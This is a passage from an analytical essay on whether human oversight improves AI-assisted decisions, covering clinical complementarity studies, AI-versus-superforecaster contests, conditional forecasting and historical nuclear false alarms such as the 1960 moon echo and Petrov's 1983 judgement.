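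The endoscopists were much better than the radiologists at judging when to defer to the AI. When the endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept it only 23% of the time. The radiologists kept theirs almost as often when they were wrong (84%) as when they were right (91%).

The radiologists also had more to gain. Either they or the AI had the right answer in 95% of cases, so someone who always knew whom to believe would have scored 95%. For the endoscopists, that ceiling was 87%. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argues that this ceiling may be the right benchmark when the stakes are high. A team can exceed it only if it finds an answer that neither the person nor the AI gave at first, as the endoscopists did 245 times.

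### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues found complementarity in three of the seven studies they analysed.

| Study | Person alone | Machine alone | Together | Rightly overruled | Wrongly overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
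| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Algorithmic correction held in all seven cases. Human correction failed in the four where the machine was more accurate than the people. Campagner and colleagues call this the dominance trap, in which a strong machine can prevent complementarity because the people working with it don't correct its remaining errors. The researchers suspect that people come to rely on such a machine too much and stop intervening.

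Their own counts don't fit that explanation very well. In the four failures, people intervened often, keeping their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, but they mostly did so in the wrong cases.

There is a simpler explanation. If the machine is more accurate, it is right in most disagreements, so anyone who overrules it at random will be wrong more often than right. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the person is right. Let s be how often people keep their answer when they are right, and t how often they keep it when they are wrong. Human correction then requires

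s / t > (1 − q) / q.

The radiologists were right in 44% of disagreements, so to do better than the machine alone, they had to be more than 1.27 times as likely to hold firm when right as when wrong. They were only 1.08 times as likely. The endoscopists were right in 58% of disagreements, so they could have done better than the machine even by overruling it at random, and they were 2.7 times as likely to hold firm when right as when wrong. The condition gets harder to meet as machines improve, even if people's own skill stays the same. If a machine were right in nine disagreements out of ten, people would have to be more than nine times as likely to hold firm when right as when wrong.

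Generalising from these studies is risky. The two largest gains came with real AI tools, while all four failures came with simulated ones. A real tool may make mistakes that an expert can recognise, such as confusing a shadow with a fracture, while a mistake planted by a researcher may offer no clue. With only seven studies, though, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

All seven also asked people to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Campagner and colleagues recommend this to keep people thinking for themselves. But HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which reproduces the abstract of a review of 52 clinical studies, reports larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output at the same time. People may defend an answer they have committed to, which would fit what the radiologists did.

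### Why no fixed rule is safe

A government cannot be sure of avoiding these problems by laying down a rule in advance, such as trusting whichever party is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider rules that turn the two parties' stated probabilities into a yes or a no. They assume that both parties are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the cases a party rates as 90% likely turn out to be real. They prove that any such rule will do worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless it always follows the same party or departs from that party only when the other is completely certain.

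In an invented example, a person and a machine each assess the same 20 warnings and give every warning either a 90% or a 30% chance of being a real attack. They agree on 18, rating nine at 90% and nine at 30%. They disagree about the other two. The person rates the first at 90% and the machine rates it at 30%, and the ratings are reversed for the second.

Suppose both disputed warnings are false, six of the nine that both parties put at 30% are also false, and all the rest are real. Each party is then perfectly calibrated and gets 16 out of 20 right. A probability of 30% amounts to 70% confidence that there is no attack, so the party that gives 90% is more confident. Trusting the more confident party means believing both disputed warnings, which lowers the score to 15. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60%, which leads to the same mistakes.

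Now suppose that both disputed warnings are real, along with eight of the nine that both parties put at 90% and two of the nine that both parties put at 30%. Each party is still perfectly calibrated and still gets 16 right, but the same rule now gets 17. The parties cannot tell which of these situations they are in from what each knows about its own reliability, so they need a record of who was right when they disagreed.

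A government could let the machine decide and allow an officer to overrule it only when certain. This exception resembles Meehl's broken-leg case, in which a person overrules a formula because they know a decisive fact it leaves out. The arrangement is safe if the officer is never wrong when certain, but the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain in 1973 that Egypt and Syria would not attack, and he was wrong.

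Peng and colleagues describe two ways around the theorem. If the parties err independently, pooling their answers helps, as it does in a jury. Otherwise, one can learn from past cases which one to trust and when. The theorem also applies only to rules that use nothing but the two probabilities, whereas the endoscopists could look at the video again.

A person who is less accurate than a machine can still improve their combined judgement if past cases are used to learn how to combine their answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model that combined people's and machines' answers about images. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a simpler formula that weights each answer by the confidence and past reliability of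 whoever gave it. They tested it on neuroscientists and three language models, who had to tell real research summaries from versions with altered results.

The models did slightly better than the neuroscientists, but adding a person improved every team of models. Pairing a model with a person also helped more than pairing it with another model, because the same questions tended to be hard for different models. When the formula for combining their judgements ignored confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

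These were old models, versions of Meta's Llama 2. Yáñez and colleagues avoided stronger ones because a person can add little to a partner that is far better. The formula also produced the final answer. The person supplied an answer and a level of confidence, much like the doctors who identified features for the formula in Dawes's biopsy example. Officials who say that "people make the call" mean the opposite arrangement, in which the machine supplies information and a person decides.

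### When both make the same mistakes

A team can choose the right answer only if somebody has it, so it matters how often both parties are wrong at once. If the person's error rate is e₁, the machine's is e₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ · √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂)).

If a person and a machine are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4% of cases, so always choosing the better answer would be right 96% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 12% of cases and the maximum falls to 88%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 82%, which leaves almost nothing to gain from working together.

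Real teams do worse than they could because they don't know whether to believe the person or the machine when the two disagree. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that once the two parties' errors are correlated beyond a certain point, no rule that uses only their answers and confidence can beat the better party alone. When errors overlap that much, the remaining disagreements are mostly cases in which both parties are close to guessing, so their confidence is little help in choosing between them.

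Guo and colleagues tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. Teams below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, which was indistinguishable from zero. Their simple formula for the threshold holds only for parties that do slightly better than chance, so a defence ministry couldn't use it on an accurate warning system. The bounds also don't apply to discussion that leads to a new answer.

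Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask whether someone who doesn't know how good an AI is can still be sure of doing better with it than without it. This uncertainty is common when models change every few months. If the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, the person can safely improve by moving a little towards its answer. If it tends to err in the same direction, its answer may reinforce the person's mistake. Using the AI is then worthwhile only if it is good enough and the person poor enough, in which case it is closer to replacing the person than to helping.

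Byun and Wilder compared people's errors with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The correlation between the errors was 0.96 on a large set of forecasting questions, but only 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. Part of the 0.96 probably reflects luck, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. Telling the model to argue against the obvious view cut the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but the combined human and model forecasts hardly improved.

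People and models don't always make the same mistakes. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* covers four Spanish exams for health professionals. On 147 questions, the human candidates' most popular answer was wrong, and only 24% of their answers were right. The models answered about 80% of these questions correctly. When the models were wrong, they picked the most popular wrong answer about as often as would be expected from its plausibility alone.

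In a security crisis, an officer and a machine may make the same mistakes because they often depend on the same sensors. If an enemy feeds a false track into the radar, both will see it. A decoy that fools only one of them has partly failed, so a capable enemy will try to build one that fools both. An officer who can telephone a second radar station or an ally can check the machine's output against a separate source, which an officer watching only the machine's screen cannot do. Having that source may matter more than experience for catching the machine's errors.

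### From the clinic to the command room

The clinical and laboratory results show governments that having a person review a good machine's output doesn't make the decision more accurate by default. Anyone who claims that it does so in a particular warning system should have evidence from that system. Vaccaro says in the MIT Sloan article that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work, and the MRI study shows how easily that could happen.

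These results are much weaker evidence of how large the gain or loss would be in a crisis. Results don't always carry over even within medicine, and moving from a hospital to an air-defence bunker is a far bigger step. *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* (Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2024) describes software that helps doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy. The software did well in controlled trials, but several trials in ordinary practice, including the paper's own, did not repeat the benefit.

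The experiments also compare the team with a person working alone, but that comparison may not be possible in early warning, because nobody can see a missile launch on the other side of the world without satellites and software. The 2024 review left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, so it doesn't cover some of the most important decisions in a crisis.

These studies also count every mistake equally. Suppose an officer dismisses 100 attack warnings and is right about 95 of them. By the usual count, this is excellent human correction. But the officer has prevented 95 false alarms, each of which would have caused a loss of F, and missed 5 real attacks, each of which caused a loss of M. The dismissals did more good than harm only if M is less than 19 times F. For a city under missile attack, M could well be larger than that. When a state that can absorb a first strike is deciding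 whether to launch nuclear weapons, F is so large that even a much less accurate officer might be worth having.

Ferrario and colleagues warn that a team can also do better on average while doing worse on some group of cases. In early warning, that group might be the real attacks. A crew that has become very good at dismissing false alarms could raise the team's overall accuracy for years while making the team more likely to miss an attack. Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report how much time and effort a gain requires. This matters in early warning because an operator with 90 seconds to decide can't use an improvement that takes ten minutes of deliberation.

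An air-defence unit under regular attack could test whether its operators add accuracy. It would ask them for a quick reading of some tracks before showing them the machine's, and later record what each object turned out to be. A few months of raids might provide cases of all eight patterns, counted separately for missed attacks and false alarms. A nuclear early-warning crew could collect cases of all eight only in exercises.

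## Who forecasts political and military events better

In forecasting contests, people and machines estimate how likely it is that a ceasefire will hold or a government will fall. The outcome is known a few weeks or months later, so the forecasts can be scored, just as hospitals can count correct diagnoses once someone finds out what was wrong with the patient. Forecasting these events is much closer to what a government has to do in a security crisis than reading a knee scan is.

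### From experts to superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed radically about where the Cold War was heading. He asked a wide range of experts for forecasts precise enough to check, then waited to see which came true. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. Harford writes in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* that the experts were no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

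Some people forecast world events much better than others. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament to forecast such events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a large group of volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, and called the most accurate of them superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times.

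The usual measure of accuracy in these contests is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the probability p that a forecaster gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

A forecaster who gives an attack an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

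The US government later sponsored the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which volunteers forecast world events with help from statistical models. Those models extended a series of past figures, such as prices or monthly counts, so they were little help on questions where no such series existed. Language models can use news reports instead, and can therefore attempt almost any question that a person can.

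### How close the machines have come

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main contest between AI systems and superforecasters. Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute runs the contest and sets 500 new questions every two weeks. The questions are about future events, so no AI system can have learned the answers in training.

Software generates half of the questions, called dataset questions, from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people bet on events, so the price of a bet serves as a probability. One example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* is whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least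 100 uniformed casualties between June and September 2025.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These p-values are too high to rule out equal skill, but they don't prove it.

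AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, which isn't surprising, because looking up a lot of figures helps answer those questions. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute thought this result more significant because market questions often need judgement about events that happen only once. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning.

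The evidence on human forecasters in this comparison is rather limited. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters made all their forecasts on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's on each market question. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 against the market's 0.100, an advantage of about 0.017. Cassi's advantage over the market on its questions was 0.022. The margins of error are several times larger than the difference between these two advantages.

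Superforecasters are a demanding standard for AI systems. Harford reports that they scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's combined index, where higher is better, compared with 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. Ministers and generals may know secrets that would improve their forecasts, but they aren't chosen for their forecasting records and may not forecast as well as superforecasters.

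AI systems have also competed directly against people. The forecasting website Metaculus holds a seasonal cup on about 50 questions. In the spring 2026 cup, whose questions included whether the United States would attack Iran, people took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *the ai superforecasters are here*. On 5 September AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer cup. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

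With so few questions and hundreds of entrants, luck affects who wins a lot, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters. Metaculus also runs a stricter test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. The AI systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. The table gives the AI team's average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

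| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won clearly in three of the first four seasons. In spring 2026 they did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but their losses tended to be larger than their wins, and the result was inconclusive. The gap was even smaller in the summer, with a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, compared with nine in the spring.

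Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. In *Telling the Future* he explains why he has changed his mind. He still thinks AI has worse judgement than people, who have learned from experience how things tend to go. But he now thinks forecasters often rely on judgement because they have no time to do the research. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If de Neufville is right, a machine may not need anything like Clausewitz's *coup d'œil* to match someone who has it.

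### Good Judgment's objections

The company Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, disputes that AI has caught up. It sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, so it has money at stake. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, two years earlier. The institute concedes that its statistical method for comparing the two gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

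Metaculus's test avoids this problem because its professionals forecast in the same season as the machines. Good Judgment cited that test in July, saying the professionals had won every season by a large margin. That was a fair description of at least most of the seasons published by then, but the results for spring and summer 2026, which came out later, do not support it.

Good Judgment also objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally debate with one another and revise their estimates as news arrives, and the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials found that teams beat individuals. Metaculus takes the median of its professionals' forecasts, which gives some of the benefit of a team but doesn't replace debate. A team of superforecasters who debated and updated their forecasts might therefore still beat the best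 AI, but a government may not be able to use one in a fast crisis. According to the Hindustan Times, superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000 per forecast, while the AI company FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars.

The choice of questions is harder to defend. The institute's market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, on which there is little data. ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

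Superforecasters had expressed similar doubts in a survey that the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, but several said this would partly reflect the number of questions on weather, sport and finance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the company's chief executive, Warren Hatch, as telling the New York Times that "machines are backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and things are changing.

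Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI's progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. The usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened and adjusts a little, seems to have failed both groups. These results fit poorly with Hatch's view, which implies that people should have an advantage here because the field is changing quickly and the past is a poor guide to it.

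Good Judgment's remaining objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on market questions, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI did no better than the market and, according to its output, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain there would be a cut, and were right, while the market probability was in the low 90s and the AI's was at one point below 90%. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so this is a small sample.

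Dominus calculated that a forecaster who repeated the price shown on the market questions would score about 70.9 on the index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Copying the price therefore can't explain why Cassi's system does so well. The superforecasters also had the price, and some of them referred to it in their reasoning. The institute told Dominus that the market price on the day forecasts are due is the right standard for systems with search tools, and its scoring ranks a system above the market only if it beats that price.

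However, Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. After he corrected for testing so many entries, none, human or machine, beat the price by enough to rule out luck. The institute's simple models, which have no search tools, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, where always answering 50% would score 50. Those models are much weaker than Cassi's, but the gap shows how much of a forecaster's apparent skill can come from that price. A market price may be available to a minister judging whether Iran will be attacked, but not to an air-defence officer judging whether a radar track is a missile.

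Good Judgment wants an open, continuing contest in which people and machines update their forecasts over different periods, on questions chosen by decision-makers. That would be a better test than any published so far.

### A good score and a useful warning

Even a fair contest could pick the wrong forecaster for a government that mainly wants to avoid a surprise attack. Suppose that two of 100 border crises end in an attack. One forecaster gives every crisis a 2% chance of attack and gets a Brier score of 0.020. Another gives 60% to the two that end in an attack and to six that don't, and 0% to the rest, and scores 0.025. Lower Brier scores are better, so the first forecaster wins, even though only the second gave warning of the two attacks.

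Suppose the government thinks a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so it should act whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 11. With the first forecaster, it never acts and misses both attacks, which is as bad as 20 false alarms. With the second, it acts eight times, catches both attacks and has six false alarms.

Many ForecastBench questions have an almost certain answer. On about half the market questions, the price is already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A government choosing a forecaster for early warning would need to know how each one did in the few cases where something unexpected happened. No published contest between superforecasters and AI includes enough surprise attacks to show this.

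### People and AI forecasting together

Professional forecasters already use AI for research, so a contest between people and machines may be between people using AI and AI alone. Three studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about what the person adds, partly because they combine people and machines in different ways.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study with students and other adults in Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three on questions from the prediction market Polymarket about economics, business and international relations, but each person gave their own forecast. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always forecasting 50% would score 25.

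| Forecaster | Error | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 14.7 | 35 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | 5.5 | – |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 10.4 | 24 |
| People who used AI to check a prior guess | 31.7 | 9 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 3.8 | 9 |
| Market price | 3.5 | – |

The people who used AI to check a guess did worse than people without AI, and on average worse than if they had said 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used the AI to support their opinion rather than challenge it. This is worrying because a leader in a crisis may well form a view first and then ask an AI about it. The nine people who worked most closely with the AI did better than any of the four models alone, but slightly worse than the market.

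Both groups are very small. The margin of error around 31.7 gives a range of 20.6 to 42.7, which is probably too narrow, because teammates discussed the questions and so their forecasts weren't independent. Ming also sorted people into groups afterwards, by how they had worked. The successful nine were more curious, more willing to admit they might be wrong and better at seeing other points of view, so teaching an official to use AI as they did might not produce the same results.

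A formula can sometimes combine forecasts better than a person can. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, asked whether a language model can improve a forecast that is already better than its own. They start with an existing forecast g, from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, and move it part of the way towards the language model's forecast f:

new forecast = g + λ · (f − g).

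Let e = g − outcome be the error of the existing forecast, and let d = f − g be the model's disagreement with that forecast. The best value of λ is minus the average of d · e, divided by the average of d². The model helps if it tends to disagree in the direction that corrects the existing forecast, even when it overshoots.

Suppose a crowd gives 80% to an event that happens and 40% to one that doesn't, for a Brier score of 0.10. A model gives 40% and 0%, for a much worse score of 0.18, but its forecast for the second event is more accurate than the crowd's. Moving the crowd's forecasts a quarter of the way towards the model's gives 70% and 30%, which improves the crowd's score to 0.09.

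Tiwari and colleagues tested whether language models could improve existing forecasts on 4,974 questions. The best model's error was 25% larger than that of the existing forecasts, but adding four models' forecasts to the existing ones still cut the error by about 3.4%. The improvement was larger where few people had traded or forecast, and on Polymarket it was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate check, showing a model the existing forecast before it answered roughly halved how much it could improve that forecast.

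On a later set of 1,173 questions the improvement was similar but could have been due to chance. The models were also fairly weak and had no search tools. Still, the result suggests that an intelligence agency could try adding a model's forecast to its analysts' secret estimate. An estimate by a few analysts resembles a market with few traders, so a model might improve it more than it would a busy public market. The agency should get the model's forecast before showing the model the analysts' estimate.

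Formulas like this need a record of past cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a rule that needs much less. A person and a machine each give a yes or a no without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that is the decision, and if they disagree, a second person settles it. At least one person has therefore approved every decision. If each person is right with probability h, the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

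h·m + h²·(1 − m) + h·(1 − h)·m.

If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the rule would be right 82.6% of the time. A majority vote of three people would be right 78.4% of the time, so in theory the rule is more accurate than both the vote and the machine alone.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested the rule on six sets of real decisions. Two sets were geopolitical, with 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and 422 from ForecastBench. On all six, the rule was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human answers. But the machine alone was more accurate still on all six, because people and machines made too many of the same errors.

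A government that insists on human approval could reasonably accept that loss of accuracy, and the rule at least lets it measure the loss in advance. The rule also requires a second officer to be available to settle disagreements, which is easy for a weekly intelligence assessment but difficult when the first officer has 90 seconds.

Harford sees another reason to keep people involved in forecasting. When experts and decision-makers work through possible futures together, they think about events they had not expected, which someone who just asks a machine for a number does not do. Tetlock and others have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments makes people less politically polarised. That could matter to a cabinet during a crisis even if its forecasts are no better than the machine's.

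### What happens if we strike, or if we wait

Nearly all of these contests test predictions of what will happen. A government in a crisis also needs conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if it strikes or if it waits.

Knowing the chance of an attack doesn't help a government decide whether to mobilise its army unless it also knows how mobilising would change that chance. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a neighbour will attack if the government does nothing. An attack would cause a loss of 10 units, and mobilising would cause a loss of 1. If mobilising would cut the chance of an attack to 40%, it would prevent an average loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, so the government should mobilise. If mobilising would frighten the neighbour and raise the chance to 70%, the government should not mobilise, even if mobilising itself caused no loss. De Neufville similarly thinks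 that forecasts in general are hard to use unless they also explain what would make an outcome more or less likely.

AI systems have been weaker at conditional forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as if they hadn't fully grasped the idea of a conditional forecast. Experts interviewed by Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average clever person. They expected a proper measurement within a few months. Companies such as Mantic already offer conditional forecasts. Mantic has done work for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

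An accurate conditional forecast, such as the chance of war if a state strikes first, can still mislead, because states don't choose at random when to strike. Imagine 100 past crises. In 50 the enemy was set on war, and war followed in 80% of them. In the other 50 the enemy was bluffing, and war followed in 20%. These rates were the same whether or not the threatened state struck first. But the threatened states often guessed the enemy's intentions correctly, so they struck in 40 of the serious cases and only 10 of the bluffs. War therefore followed in 68% of the crises where they struck and 32% of those where they didn't, even though striking had no effect on the chance of war.

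War then followed 34 of the 50 strikes (68%) but only 16 of the 50 decisions to wait (32%). A forecaster who learned from this record would correctly say that war is about twice as likely in crises where the threatened state strikes. But striking had no effect on whether war came, and was only more common when war was already coming.

A leader needs a causal forecast, which estimates what the strike itself would change. One way to get it is to work out the chance of war separately for each kind of enemy, z, and then average over how common each kind is:

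P(war if we strike) = Σ P(war | strike, z) · P(z).

Here that gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50%, and the sum for waiting is the same.

Machines could have an advantage in this kind of work. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and nobody would ask a panel of superforecasters to assess them all. An AI system could do it with some extra computing. At least one company does something similar, although nobody has published a study of how well it works. The calculation also depends on including the right facts. In the example, that means knowing how likely the enemy is to be bluffing, which is usually what the intelligence services are trying to find out.

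Checking a causal forecast is harder still. If a government strikes, it never learns what would have happened had it waited. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from that point many times to see what the decision changed, then compare that with an AI's forecast. They hope to learn how much less accurate AI is at conditional and causal forecasts than at ordinary ones. The gap might be about the same in real politics, but it might not be, because foreign leaders don't follow the game's rules.

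## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes in real crises

Forecasting contests score people and machines on hundreds of questions with known answers. Nobody publishes a score like that for real attack warnings, so people who argue about these warnings rely on a few well-known cases. In some, an officer caught a machine's mistake, while in others an officer believed a machine that was wrong or misread one that was right.

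### The moon over Norway

On 5 October 1960 NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, received an alarm from its new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. According to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the signals indicated a massive Soviet nuclear attack with 99.9% certainty. The Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS* says planners wanted this radar network to give commanders at least 15 minutes' warning before impact, so NORAD had little time to check whether the alarm was real.

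The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. Its pulses were strong enough to reach the moon and come back, and the designers hadn't prepared the computer for echoes from so far away.

Accounts differ on who caught the error. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* gives the popular version, in which Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. He was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviet Union wouldn't attack a country while its leader was there. In Orlando's account, in RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, the radar station explained the echoes before NORAD had told the president. If the station would have found the fault anyway, Slemon's question was clever but didn't affect the outcome.

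Still, it was a good question, because Khrushchev's whereabouts were a decisive fact that anyone could check and that the machine didn't have, much like the professor's broken leg in Meehl's example. A later system could include foreign leaders' travel plans, but only if somebody thought to add them.

The computer reported 99.9% certainty, but it could select only from the explanations its designers had given it, and the moon wasn't one of them. Any system that reports its own confidence can make the same error. If 5% of alarms have a cause the designers never thought of, the system shouldn't report more than 95% certainty for any alarm, however clear the signal looks, unless something rules those causes out.

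On 9 November 1979 NORAD reported a Soviet missile attack, and an official woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. He was about to call Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. Officers caught the error by checking with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, so they relied more on a second source of data and a telephone than on intuition.

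### Petrov's reasoning in numbers

People who say that a human must stay in control usually have Stanislav Petrov in mind. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite early-warning system. Oko reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov's instructions were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack, which never came. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

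He later explained that five missiles seemed far too few for a first strike, that Oko was new and he didn't fully trust it, and that the ground radars showed nothing.

Invented figures show how far this kind of reasoning can go. Let p be the chance of an attack before the warning, d the chance that Oko detects a real attack and f the chance that it gives a false alarm when there is none. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a warning is real is

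P(attack | warning) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, d is 99% and f is 1 in 1,000. In 10 million such nights, 1,000 would bring an attack. Oko would detect 990 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms on the other nights. So only about 9% of its warnings would be real, despite its high detection rate and low false-alarm rate.

If only 1 real attack in 50 looked like five missiles, but every false alarm did, then about 20 of the 990 real attacks that Oko detected would match what Petrov saw, along with all 10,000 false alarms. The chance of a real attack would fall to about 0.2%.

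The result depends heavily on p, and tensions were unusually high in September 1983. A Soviet fighter had just shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

| Chance of attack before the warning | After the warning | After seeing only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 17% |

A 17% chance of nuclear attack is still worrying. If the ground radars would miss a real attack one time in ten at that stage, and would never report one during a false alarm, then a lack of radar detections lowers the chance to 2%. But ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so Petrov had to wait for this evidence.

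The figure of 1 in 50 is also a guess about American strategy. A planner might fire a few missiles first to destroy the enemy's command posts. If 1 in 5 real attacks looked like that, the 17% would rise to 67%.

None of the steps in Petrov's reasoning requires consciousness. Engineers could have programmed Oko to count the missiles, compare the total with what Soviet strategists expected and check the ground radars. The calculation is easy once someone sees that the number of missiles matters. Petrov saw this within minutes, but Oko's designers apparently hadn't built in such a check. The case is therefore good evidence that people could fill gaps in a 1983 warning system, but weak evidence that no machine could do the same. Asking a current language model about five missiles wouldn't settle the question, because its training data includes accounts of Petrov.

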